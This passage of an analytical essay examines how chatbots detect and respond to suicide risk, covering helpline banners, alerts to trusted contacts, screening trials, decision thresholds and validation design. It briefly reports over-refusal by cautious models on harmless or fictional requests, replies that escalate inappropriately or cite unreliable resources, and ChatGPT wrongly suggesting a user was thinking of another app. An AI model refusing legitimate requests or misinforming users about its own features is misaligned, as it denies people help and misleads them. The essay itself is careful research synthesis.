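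A direct question about suicide can correct a false alarm immediately. A novelist can answer that the suicide note is for a book, and a person in danger gets a chance to say so. But many doctors worry that asking will put the idea into someone's head. In a survey of 170 German primary care physicians cited in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014), 23% said they would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients because it might encourage suicidal thoughts.

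Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers, published between 2001 and 2013, that had examined whether asking people about suicide increases suicidal thoughts. None reported a statistically significant increase. In the largest comparison they describe, researchers asked 1,172 high-school students about suicide and did not ask another 1,170. Two days later, the students who had answered the questions were less distressed than the others.

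The review also suggests that talking about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts, but the evidence for this is weaker. Several of the 13 papers tested telephone counselling, follow-up calls or a school programme, so asking about suicide may not by itself explain the improvement. A statistically non-significant result also doesn't rule out a modest harm. *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, a randomised trial among primary care patients with signs of depression, found that screening did not appear to make people feel that life was not worth living. At follow-up, 28.0% of one group and 24.1% of the other reported this feeling, a non-significant difference. But Shaughnessy, a professor of family medicine who summarised the trial for doctors, notes that it was only large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase. The trial could easily have missed a rise from 24% to 30%.

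A later meta-analysis by Blades and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with more data. According to The Mental Elf, a site that summarises mental health research, they found that taking part in suicide-related research does no harm on average and often helps, especially among adolescents.

Some people can still get worse even when the average does not. One study in Dazzi and colleagues' review followed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts through 764 assessment sessions. Their suicidal feelings rose during 16.4% of the sessions and fell during 17.5%. A letter replying to the review, *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, objects that nobody can rule out that a particular participant will die by suicide after answering questions about it. That is true, but a person could also die because no one asked.

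Asking also improves detection, because people often do not raise the subject themselves. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested a language-based model that used people's writing to estimate how much help they needed. The model did better when people also answered an explicit question about suicidality. Part of the gain may come from the reference standard, because the therapists rated each person's suicidality just before judging their need for help.

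In most of this research, a person asked the questions, usually in a clinic, a school or a study that participants had agreed to join. A chatbot's question may feel different, particularly if it comes up whenever a story turns dark. Some people dislike being asked about suicide even by a health worker. *Women's awareness of perinatal mental health conditions* found that a minority of women in two regions of India thought such questions could cause distress or were unacceptable. Still, the evidence gives little reason for a chatbot to avoid asking when there is cause for concern.

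### Showing a helpline

Anthropic's banner is a good example of a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner offers helplines and a free tool for writing a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through a crisis. Users can dismiss the banner, and using or ignoring it does not affect their account. Anthropic does not send the conversation to the helpline. The company says it would rather offer support that someone does not need than miss a person who could use it, which fits its decision to have the classifier also flag fiction about suicide.

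After the banner appears, it won't appear again for about two hours. This spares a novelist from seeing it after every paragraph, but an unneeded banner can block a needed one. Suppose someone pastes in a short story about suicide at nine o'clock and dismisses the banner. At ten, they write that the story is about themselves. The classifier may flag that message correctly, but the banner will not return until about eleven. Claude can still recommend a helpline in its reply. If it doesn't, an evaluation that counts only the classifier's flags will record a success, even though the user received no offer of help when they were in danger.

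The banner's benefits are much less clear than its drawbacks. No published study seems to have measured how many people contact a helpline after a chatbot recommends one. A company could count clicks on a helpline link, but a click does not show that the person spoke to anyone, and the count would miss people who dial the number instead.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case in which this gap mattered. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, discussed her suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months but did not tell her parents, her best friend or her therapist. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line. She died by suicide in February 2025, and it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. A study that scored only whether the chatbot gave a referral would count her case as a success. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University,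 told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to reach a human trained in assessing suicide risk, and that these tools do not connect people to one.

Referrals often fail in clinics too. *Improving Suicide Prevention in Primary Care*, a review, recommends writing a safety plan during the appointment because suicidal patients often do not follow up on referrals to mental health services. In *Effect of a Motivational Interviewing–Based Intervention on Initiation of Mental Health Treatment*, 159 adolescents who had screened positive for suicide risk in emergency departments received either a brief intervention designed to get them into treatment or enhanced usual care. Those who received the intervention were no more likely to start treatment within two months. If a trained person talking to patients cannot reliably get them into treatment, a banner probably cannot either.

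### Changing how the chatbot replies

A flag can also change the conversation, as when OpenAI's router sends a message to a model that reasons before it answers. A more careful chatbot can be less useful to a user who is not at risk, for example if it refuses the request or repeats a helpline number.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, refused 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. It responded appropriately to 98.6% of clearly dangerous single messages, and 86% of its responses in longer conversations were appropriate. Anthropic also tested ambiguous requests, including fiction and indirect expressions of distress, but did not report a separate refusal rate for them. A cautious model is most likely to refuse someone by mistake on these requests.

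A cautious reply can harm people who really are at risk if it ends the conversation. Judd and colleagues examined this in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* by asking 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b. Each client made seven disclosures, one per message, such as a past suicide attempt, hopelessness or a diagnosis of depression. The participants worded the disclosures themselves and marked each of the 829 replies on five criteria: whether it named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, gave a specific resource and invited the person to keep talking.

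The model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged people to seek support, but only 14% of its replies invited them to say more. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start to 0.8% by the seventh message. Over the same turns, the odds that the model named the risk rose by 62% roughly every two turns, so an evaluator who scored only recognition of risk would have seen an improvement.

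The cause of this withdrawal is uncertain. Every message added a new risk factor, so by the seventh message the conversation was longer and also contained more signs of danger. The study cannot separate their effects because it had no comparison group of long conversations about harmless topics. It also tested only one open model, from 2025, and did not measure how real users would react.

An experiment by Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, comes closer to testing what a flag does. They gave eight models posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm from three collections of social media posts. In some runs the model saw only the post. In others it also received labels describing the signs of risk in the post, a response protocol developed with clinicians, or both. A language model then checked each reply for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving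 false information, and marked it as risky if it had at least one.

The labels made some models less likely to refuse, but they did not make the replies safer. On posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, adding the labels significantly raised the share of risky replies for four of the eight models and significantly lowered it for none. GPT-4o mini's share rose from 39% to 57%. With the labels, some models recommended irrelevant or unreliable resources or escalated inappropriately.

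The protocol told the models how to acknowledge the disclosure, check whether the person was safe and guide them to support. On its own it had the opposite effect, significantly reducing risky replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. When the models also received the labels, the share of risky replies to the Reddit posts fell to between 2% and 3% for every model.

A detector that only tells a chatbot that a user may be suicidal could therefore make the reply worse, even when the flag is correct. The instructions produced most of the benefit without the labels. Detection may still be necessary, because people on a suicide forum are mostly at risk already, and the experiment does not show how the protocol would affect replies to an ordinary request or a crime novel. Goel and colleagues also developed the protocol and adapted the scoring rubric, so the rubric may favour the kind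 of reply the protocol encourages. Most of the models were small or old, and all of them answered single posts instead of holding conversations.

### Review by a person and alerts to others

Human review can prevent a false alarm from reaching anyone else, but the user still loses some privacy, because a stranger may read a conversation that the user thought only software would see. Reviews also take staff time. In the earlier illustration, Verily's filter would flag about 8.5 million ChatGPT users a week. If each review took five minutes, OpenAI would need nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers. OpenAI avoids a workload like this in its Trusted Contact feature, where people review a case only when software detects a serious concern about a user who has set up the feature. If 1% of users had set it up and Verily's filter flagged them at the same rate, about 180 reviewers would be enough.

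False alarms also delay help for people at risk. OpenAI aims to review these alerts in under an hour, but a reviewer who has to read five harmless conversations for every dangerous one will reach the dangerous one later. Slingshot's psychologists had the same difficulty in the first round of the Ash audit.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI introduced on 7 May 2026, has several steps intended to limit the harm of a mistaken alert. A user nominates one adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time.

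If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, the user sees a notice that ChatGPT may notify the contact, along with suggested ways to start a conversation with that person directly. Trained reviewers then look at the situation. If they think it may be serious, the contact receives an email, text message or in-app notification that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, with a request to check in and a link to advice on how to do so.

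Leaving out the transcript protects some of the user's privacy, but the message still reveals the most sensitive fact in the conversation. Without the transcript, the contact also can't judge whether the alert is right. A sister who receives it, for example, can't see that the passage that triggered it came from a novel. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through. The user's consent makes a false alert easier to forgive, since the user chose the contact and knew that an alert was possible.

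The same consent limits how many people the feature can help. If the detector and reviewers identified 95% of users at risk but only 5% of those users had a trusted contact, a contact would be alerted for fewer than 5% of the people at risk. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that neither a reporter who used ChatGPT nor her editor had ever received a notice about the feature. When a colleague set up a new account and asked about it by voice, ChatGPT at first suggested she might be thinking of another app. The feature does not work in voice conversations, though OpenAI says it is working on this.

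Suicide prevention experts told NPR that the idea had promise but might not reach the people who need it most. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, said that people in her focus groups wanted a way to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. People who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and naming a contact means asking someone to worry about them.

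OpenAI's parental controls instead alert a parent or guardian when a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress, rather than someone the teenager chose as easy to talk to. A correct alert could prompt a parent to act in time, but a false one could start a frightening argument or reveal something private, and in a violent home even a correct alert could put the teenager in danger. Axios' *Task force recommends against routine suicide screening for kids* (2022) reports that the expert panel that advises on preventive care in the United States had similar worries about screening in clinics, where false positives could cause stigma and needless worry about children's mental health.

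### Calling emergency services

Both errors do the most harm when the response is an emergency call. If a case is missed, someone in immediate danger may die, while a false alarm may lead to a police visit or a forced stay in hospital. ChatGPT may urge a user to call emergency services, but it leaves the call to the user. A helpline may go further. According to Anthropic's help page, helplines generally keep conversations confidential unless the person answering believes there is an immediate and serious risk. Even then, the helpline will usually try to work with the caller first.

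Clinicians hesitate too, even though they know their patients and can examine them. *It's so scary, and you're so alone with it* reports interviews with primary care clinicians about managing suicide risk. The clinicians regarded a transfer to acute care as a last resort because it could harm the patient and the patient's trust in them.

A chatbot company would have to make this decision with much less information. In the earlier illustration, reviewers who were right 90% of the time raised the PPV from 16% to 63%. That would be high enough for showing a banner, but if the company called emergency services for every confirmed flag, more than a third of the calls would be about people who were not at risk.

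### Does finding people at risk prevent suicide attempts?

If a missed case costs the help that a flag would have brought, then its cost depends on whether that help works. The best-known evidence comes from ED-SAFE, a study of 1,376 adults in eight US emergency departments. Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, compared three approaches, which the hospitals adopted one after another:

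| Approach | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 23% |
| Screening of every patient in the department | 377 | 22% |
| Screening plus an intervention | 502 | 18% |

The intervention was supposed to include a further risk assessment by a doctor, a written safety plan and up to seven phone calls over the following year. Trained advisers, most of them psychologists, made the calls and could also speak to a relative or friend the patient had chosen. Compared with usual care, about one fewer person attempted suicide for every 20 patients, and there were 30% fewer attempts in total.

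Screening alone made no measurable difference, even though it found more people. *Improving Suicide Risk Screening and Detection in the Emergency Department* reports that the share of visits with a documented screening rose from 26% to 84% during the project, and the share in which staff detected a risk rose from 2.9% to 5.7%.

Most of the benefit probably came from the phone calls. According to hospital records, only 17 patients received the study's standard assessment from a doctor, although 89% received some assessment of suicide risk. Only 37% of the patients who took the first call said they had been given a written safety plan. By contrast, 61% of all patients in the intervention phase completed at least one call, and half of those completed six or more.

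The harm from missing a case depends on what help a flag would have brought. Suppose a detector misses 100 people with the same level of risk as the patients in ED-SAFE. If a flag would have brought them the full intervention, missing them would lead to about five more people attempting suicide within a year. If it would have brought only screening and usual care, the best estimate is about one more, and the true effect may be zero. A company could therefore prevent more attempts by finding 60% of the people at risk and following up with each of them than by finding 95% and only showing them a phone number.

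ED-SAFE has limits as evidence for this. Its phases ran one after another, so other changes over those years could have affected the results. The estimate for screening alone is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% fewer attempts to 41% more. Staff already knew that everyone in the study had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts, so the study compared outcomes after detection and did not follow anyone the hospitals missed.

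Results from whole groups of patients are more useful here, because they include the people whom staff did not identify. In *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care*, Richards, Cruz and colleagues studied 19 primary care practices in Washington State that introduced a programme of screening, risk assessment and safety planning on randomly chosen dates. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, 6.0 in every 10,000 patients attempted suicide within 90 days of a visit under usual care, compared with 4.5 under the programme. That is one fewer person attempting suicide for about every 6,700 patients, although the confidence interval runs from about 3,800 to 25,000.

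It is unclear which part of the programme reduced suicide attempts. Staff made only 5.5 more safety plans per 10,000 patients than before. If those extra plans explained the whole drop of 1.5 attempts per 10,000, more than a quarter of the people who received them would have attempted suicide within 90 days without one. That seems too high, so the rest of the programme or chance probably explains part of the drop.

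The US Preventive Services Task Force, the panel whose worries Axios reported, is not yet convinced that screening people without symptoms prevents suicide. It recommends that doctors screen all adults for depression, but it has found too little evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of screening adults for suicide risk, according to *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2026), a summary of its current position. It reached the same conclusion about suicide risk screening for children and adolescents, according to Healio's *USPSTF finalizes recommendations on anxiety, depression, suicide risk screening in youth* (2022).

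This rating means that the Task Force could not tell whether screening does more good than harm. It is not advice against screening, despite the headline on the Axios article. Faced with the same uncertainty, the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended screening from the age of 12. The rating covers only people who show no recognised signs of suicide risk. It is therefore relevant to a company that scans everyone's ordinary conversations for hidden risk, but it does not justify a chatbot ignoring a user who says that they want to die.

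Better detection alone is unlikely to show how much harm missed cases and false alarms cause. Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) reports that a Dallas health system identified five times as many at-risk patients within five years of introducing universal screening. The increase shows that staff had previously overlooked many people, but not that finding them prevented any deaths. Similarly, Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025) note in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* that researchers have validated software that searches health records but have seldom tested whether using it reduces suicide attempts. They designed a trial in three health systems to test this.

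*Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes the ED-SAFE intervention as cost-effective but difficult for hospitals to sustain without research support. Like ED-SAFE, Trusted Contact involves someone close to the person at risk. But ED-SAFE's advisers could call this contact up to four times, whereas OpenAI sends a short message with a link to advice. The ED-SAFE results therefore don't show that an alert from ChatGPT would work.

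### Do false alarms drive people away?

Keeman and Keeman argued for erring toward false alarms because a reviewer only has to look again, and Anthropic takes a similar view of unneeded banners. The opposing view is that a mistaken response can make people feel watched, dismissed or betrayed, so they stop talking. People who use language models for mental health support often say that they value the apparent privacy and the absence of stigma, as Judd and colleagues note, and a visible flag may take these away.

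Each view fits some responses better than others. If a reviewer looks at a conversation and takes no action, the user may never know. A banner is visible but easy to ignore. A message to a parent is not private and is hard to take back, and a teenager who has been through one false alarm may avoid saying anything that could cause another. Fear can have this effect even before a false alarm. The essay from Speaking of Suicide explained that some people already deny suicidal thoughts because they fear the police will take them to hospital.

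If false alarms make people say less, they also cause missed cases. Suppose a company makes its detector more sensitive, so that it catches 90% of at-risk users who write openly about suicide instead of 80%. Some of these users learn from the extra alarms which words trigger a banner or a message to a relative, and they stop using those words. If more than about 11% of these users go silent, the detector will catch fewer people than before, because 90% of the remaining 89% is about 80%.

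The company might not notice, because its detector would still catch 90% of the cases that clinicians could find in the transcripts. The people who had gone silent would now write like Beth, so clinicians wouldn't find them. The number of flags might fall, which the company could easily take as a sign that fewer users were suicidal.

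## Where should the threshold for acting be set?

A needless helpline banner does much less harm than a needless message to a relative, so a company should show the banner on much weaker evidence. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out how to set such thresholds for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis, and their method also works for a chatbot.

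### The threshold probability

Let p be the probability that a user is at risk. The product can act or do nothing, and the user is either at risk or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the threshold by giving each outcome a value:

| | User at risk | User not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Product acts | U1 | U2 |
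| Product does nothing | U3 | U4 |

The benefit of a true flag, B, is U1 − U3, the difference that acting makes to a user at risk. The harm of a false alarm, H, is U4 − U2. On average, acting does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as

p > H / (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B, the benefit of acting when a user is at risk, to H, the harm of acting when a user is not. A user at risk loses B when the detector misses them. If a missed case is 200 times as bad as a needless hotline message, the product should show the message whenever the probability of risk is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If a missed case is only four times as bad as a needless alert to a relative, the product should send the alert only when the probability is above 1/5, or 20%. Both ratios are illustrations.

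The formula gives the wrong answer if p and B refer to different target conditions. Suppose some form of help prevents a fifth of suicide attempts, about what the full ED-SAFE intervention achieved, and receiving it does a thousandth as much harm as an attempt. Suppose also that 2% of users who are now suicidal would attempt suicide without this help. If a model detects present suicidal thoughts, acting on a correct flag prevents an attempt in 0.4% of cases (a fifth of 2%), so the threshold is 0.1% divided by 0.4%, or a 25% probability of suicidal thoughts. If a model predicts attempts directly, the threshold is 0.1% divided by 20%, or a 0.5% probability of an attempt.

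These two thresholds describe the same policy, because a user with a 25% chance of being suicidal has a 0.5% chance of making an attempt. But a company that applied the 25% threshold to a model that predicts attempts would withhold help from nearly everyone who could benefit. Djulbegovic and colleagues call this error double counting, because the calculation counts the chance of the bad outcome twice.

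The threshold also depends on whether the help works. If the help prevented only one attempt in 50, its harm would exceed its benefit even for a user who was certainly suicidal, so no detector could be accurate enough to justify it.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the threshold probability to compare whole detectors. Their measure, net benefit, subtracts the false flags from the true ones after converting them to the same scale:

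net benefit = true flags − false flags × threshold / (1 − threshold)

The last fraction is how much of a true flag's benefit one false flag cancels. It is 1/200 at the hotline threshold and 1/4 at the threshold for alerting a relative.

In the earlier illustration, Verily's filter checked a million users at a base rate of 0.15% and raised 1,485 true flags and 7,988 false ones. Its net benefit for showing a hotline message is 1,485 − 7,988/200, or about 1,445, which makes it as useful as a filter that found 1,445 people at risk and raised no false alarms. For alerting a relative, the net benefit is 1,485 − 7,988/4, or about −512, so the company would do better to alert nobody.

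For a yes-or-no flag, net benefit is positive whenever the PPV is above the threshold. The filter's PPV of 16% is well above the threshold for a hotline message but below the threshold for alerting a relative. The hotline message would still be worthwhile if specificity fell to the 85.9% that Nelson and colleagues measured on NVIDIA's messages. A million users would then produce about 141,000 false alarms, but the PPV of about 1% would still be twice the hotline message's threshold, and the net benefit would be about 781.

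A detector should also do better than acting for everyone. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an invented example of a test that does not. Of 100 men with a raised level of a protein linked to prostate cancer, 25 have an aggressive tumour. A new blood marker would send 72 of the men for a biopsy and find 22 of the tumours. If doctors are willing to do ten biopsies to find one such cancer, the marker's net benefit is 16.4 per 100 men, compared with 16.7 for a biopsy in all of them. The marker does slightly worse because the 25 needless biopsies it avoids do not make up for the three cancers it misses.

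A chatbot could act for everyone by keeping a helpline link on every screen. Assuming the link helped people as much as a message does, it would be better than the filter only if missing a case were more than about 66,000 times as bad as showing the link needlessly. The ratio may be that high for a small link in a menu, but it is unlikely to be that high for a message that interrupts every conversation.

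To specify the ratio of harms, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking clinicians something they can answer from ordinary practice, such as how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. They give the example of a urologist who would do no more than ten, which implies a threshold of 10%. He thinks his colleagues' thresholds should fall between 5% and 20%. Nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, in his view, because that is roughly the rate among all 70-year-old men and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. Researchers can then calculate net benefit across the whole range, called a decision curve, instead of defending a single threshold.

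A chatbot company could ask people who have been suicidal, and their relatives, how many needless alerts they would accept for each justified one. If they would accept four, the threshold is 20%, and if they would accept nine, it is 10%.

### Adding a second test

The company could make alerts to relatives worthwhile by having a person check each flag first. Suppose the reviewer has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the filter's. About 1,337 true flags and 399 false ones remain, so the PPV rises from 16% to 77%. Net benefit at the 20% threshold rises from −512 to about +1,237.

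The next table gives the net benefit per million users at several thresholds. Acting for nobody always scores zero.

| Threshold | False alarms accepted per true flag | Act for everyone | Filter alone | Filter, then reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | −3,493 | 1,445 | 1,335 |
| 2% | 49 | −18,878 | 1,322 | 1,328 |
| 10% | 9 | −109,444 | 597 | 1,292 |
| 20% | 4 | −248,125 | −512 | 1,237 |
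| 50% | 1 | −997,000 | −6,503 | 937 |

Adding a reviewer makes the hotline message less useful, because the reviewer wrongly dismisses 148 people at risk and the false alarms removed would have done little harm. The product should therefore show the hotline immediately and wait for a reviewer only before alerting someone else. For alerts to relatives, the company doesn't need to know the exact ratio of harms, because using the reviewer is the best of these options at any threshold from about 2% to 77%.

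The assumption that errors are independent is optimistic, but even if it fails, the alerts have a positive net benefit at the 20% threshold as long as the reviewer still confirms 90% of the true flags and rejects at least a third of the false ones.

Reviews also take staff time and intrude on users' privacy. Vickers and colleagues account for the burden of a test by asking how many times one would be willing to perform it to find a single case if it were perfect. A company willing to carry out 100 reviews to find one person at risk would count each review as a loss of 1/100 of a true flag. The 9,473 reviews would then reduce the net benefit from 1,237 to 1,142. If the company were willing to carry out only ten, the net benefit would be about 290, and at seven it would be negative.

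Pauker and Kassirer showed that a second test is useful only between two probabilities. Below the lower limit, even a positive result would leave the patient under the threshold for treatment, and above the upper limit, even a negative result would leave the patient over it. For this reviewer and a 20% threshold, the limits are about 1.4% and 70%, ignoring the cost of a review. Flags from Verily's filter have a 16% probability of being correct, which is well inside that range. At the specificity measured on NVIDIA's messages, however, that probability is about 1%, and a positive review would raise it only to 16%, still below the threshold, so a company can't rely on reviewers to make up for a detector that raises too many false alarms.

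The upper limit matters for users in obvious danger. If a message leaves little doubt that someone needs help now, a review could delay the response by up to an hour and is unlikely to change the decision.

A follow-up question from the chatbot can also serve as a second test, and it costs much less than a reviewer. Suppose the chatbot asks every flagged user whether they are thinking about suicide, and 60% of those at risk and 2% of the others say yes. Of the 1,051 users who say yes, 85% would be at risk. Alerting the relatives of only these 1,051 users would have a net benefit of about 851 at the 20% threshold. That is less than with the reviewer, but nobody would have to read the conversations.

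A user's denial of suicidal thoughts should not rule out every response. In this example, 594 of the 8,422 users who deny them are at risk, or 7%. That proportion is too low to justify alerting a relative, but it is 14 times the threshold for showing a hotline number. Beth's transcript showed no risk because she denied any suicidal thoughts, but she would still receive a hotline number if something else she wrote had triggered a flag.

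Chatbots often fail to ask users whether they are at risk. The clinicians who rated conversations for Bentley and colleagues rarely thought that a chatbot had overlooked a risk, but about half the time they faulted it for not establishing whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Adding the question may therefore improve these products more than a better detector would. Byun and colleagues label the first ambiguous hint of a crisis separately from the message that makes it explicit, and these labels are a convenient way to decide when to ask. A chatbot could ask after the hint and take stronger action only after the explicit message.

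### From scores to probabilities

A threshold of 20% refers to the actual chance that a user is at risk. A classifier's score of 0.2 can be treated as a 20% chance only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of users who score 0.2 are at risk.

A classifier calibrated on a test set in which half of the messages are crises will greatly overestimate the probability of a crisis in ordinary traffic. At a base rate of 0.15%, a score of 90% corresponds to a true probability of only about 1.3%. To apply a 20% threshold, the company would have to act only on scores above 99.4%, and even the 0.5% threshold would require a score of about 77%. These conversions assume that the cases and non-cases in the test set resemble those in real use, which is often untrue.

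When the detector is a language model that answers only yes or no, its threshold depends partly on the wording of its instructions. In one experiment, five clinicians independently labelled 200 segments of real conversations with a mental health chatbot for suicide and crisis risk. The researchers gave one language model five sets of instructions, each telling it to flag risk more readily than the one before. Judged against the clinicians' consensus, the share of cases the model missed fell from 87% to zero, while false alarms rose.

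The researchers conclude that a detector can miss almost nobody if the product can tolerate the extra false alarms. Their experiment shows that a sensitivity means little without the instructions that produced it, since the same model could look useless or perfect depending on them. But missing nobody is less impressive on its own, because a detector that flagged all 200 segments would have done the same. The model's errors were concentrated in segments on which the clinicians disagreed, so some of the false alarms may have been messages that one of the five clinicians would also have flagged.

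Different models can apply different thresholds when given the same instructions. Keeman and Keeman compared three LLM judges, which flagged between 10.7% and 16.2% of the same messages. A company that replaces its model may therefore change its threshold without intending to.

*MHDash* reports that some models ranked conversations consistently by severity but assigned them to the wrong risk levels. Moving the threshold could fix much of this, so the error is easier to correct than a failure to tell cases from non-cases. If a model ranked a suicidal user below someone who was merely tired, no threshold could flag the first without also flagging the second.

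### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Researchers often try several thresholds on their test data, choose the one that works best and report its accuracy on the same data. This overstates how accurate the detector would be on new cases, because the chosen threshold partly fits chance features of the test data.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured the effect with real PHQ-9 scores. They combined 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression, and treated the participants as a complete population. In that population the best cutoff was 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. The usual cutoff is 10. Levis and colleagues think the difference may come from mixing studies with different kinds of diagnostic interview, and they do not recommend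 8 for clinical use. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and found the best cutoff for each sample.

| People in each sample | Range of "best" cutoffs | Samples that chose 7, 8 or 9 | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 45% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 79% | 1.8 percentage points |

Estimated sensitivity was 4.9 points too high in samples of 200 and 2.2 points too high in samples of 500. Average specificity stayed within one point of the true value at every sample size, mainly because there were about nine people without depression for every person with it. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff at 8 in advance, sensitivity was almost unbiased too, even in samples of 100.

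The range of cutoffs is more worrying than the average bias. All of the samples came from the same population, so chance alone produced a cutoff of 2 in one and 21 in another. Researchers who find an unusual cutoff in a small study often conclude that their patients need a different cutoff from the standard one. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases. The best cutoff differed from the standard one in 76% of them, and the researchers in 40% of those studies recommended using their own.

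Tests of risk detectors are open to the same bias. Farinhas and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to catch 95% of unsafe messages, using the same 42 or so messages they used to compare the classifiers. Choosing the best of five prompts after seeing their results has a similar effect to choosing the best of five cutoffs. So does rewording a prompt until it catches the cases it missed. A developer can easily do that 50 times without thinking of it as setting a threshold. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold or prompt on one set of data and measure accuracy on another. Levis and colleagues also recommend publishing the accuracy at every possible cutoff. A company could then see how the detector performs at the threshold its product needs, which may differ from the one the researchers preferred.

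### Do the weights put a price on lives?

Any threshold for acting implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm, whether or not anyone writes it down. A company that acts when the probability of risk reaches t behaves as if a missed case were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. If it sends a message at 20%, it treats missing a suicidal user as four times as bad as sending a needless message. Many people will find it offensive to say this, because it seems to put a value on a life. If the company alerts relatives only when it is 90% sure, it treats a missed case as one ninth as bad as a needless alert. Vickers and Elkin built their method on this relationship, taking the probability at which a patient would choose treatment as evidence of how that patient weighs the two errors.

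Statistical rules that look neutral also weigh missed cases against false alarms. Levis and colleagues chose their cutoffs by maximising sensitivity plus specificity, which they describe as by far the most common method in studies of depression screening. This is equivalent to maximising net benefit with the threshold set at the base rate. In their data, where about 10% of people were depressed, the rule weights a missed case roughly nine times as heavily as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.15%, it weights a missed case 666 times as heavily, whether the product responds by showing a banner or calling an ambulance. A rule that accepted no missed cases at all would require acting on every user, even if the action were alerting their relatives.

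A ratio of four means that missing a user at risk is treated as four times as bad as a needless alert. This does not equate a life with four needless alerts, because most people who are suicidal at a given moment do not die by suicide, and an alert would not save everyone who would otherwise die. If alerts prevented one death for every 1,000 users correctly flagged and had no other benefit, a ratio of four would make a death about 4,000 times as bad as a needless alert.

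A better objection is that the company chooses the ratio, and the user has to accept the resulting threshold. A patient considering a biopsy can discuss it with a doctor and settle on a threshold that suits them. The company's interests also differ from the user's. It pays the reviewers and may be publicly blamed for a death, but it does not have to live with a relative who was mistakenly told something private. Practical limits can also change a threshold when nobody's view of the harms has changed. *Beyond Simulations* reports that Slingshot raised the number of judge runs needed to send an Ash conversation for review because its psychologists could not keep up.

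Companies could publish the threshold for each action, along with the ratio it implies, so that clinicians and users could dispute it. Users could also help set the threshold for alerts that go to someone they have chosen. ChatGPT users already name a trusted contact in advance, and OpenAI could ask them then how sure it should be before messaging that person.

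## What would a sound validation study look like?

Slingshot's audit of Ash came close to a proper validation study, because clinicians read a random sample of conversations without knowing which the software had flagged. But the sample contained only six cases, and Ash is a mental health app. A company or outside evaluator could test a general-purpose chatbot the same way, but include far more users and make the main decisions before anyone sees the results.

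### The protocol

1. State the target condition and what the product does after a flag. The target condition determines the reference standard, and the action determines how much each kind of error matters.
2. Fix the model version, its instructions and the threshold in advance, and publish the plan. Researchers who choose among prompts or thresholds after seeing the results will overstate the detector's accuracy. The plan should also fix the unit of analysis. People are usually the best unit, counted over a set period such as a week, because the product shows banners to people and alerts their relatives.
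3. Draw users at random, or take everyone who used the product in a given period. Most of them will have asked about recipes or homework, and the study needs them to measure false alarms realistically. Then add extra users who scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are likely to be more common, and weight the results so that these users don't count for more than their true share.
4. Apply the same reference standard to flagged and unflagged users, to avoid verification bias. If the target is the text, at least two clinicians should read each user's messages independently. If it is the user's present state, someone has to interview the user within a day or two.
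5. Keep the raters from learning the detector's result. A transcript can give it away, because a chatbot that has noticed danger often changes its tone or adds a hotline number. Raters can record a judgement from the user's messages alone before they see the replies.
6. Publish the full two-by-two table with confidence intervals, both overall and for each language, age group and kind of case or non-case. Include the users whom the raters could not classify, and report separately whether each flagged user actually received the intended help.
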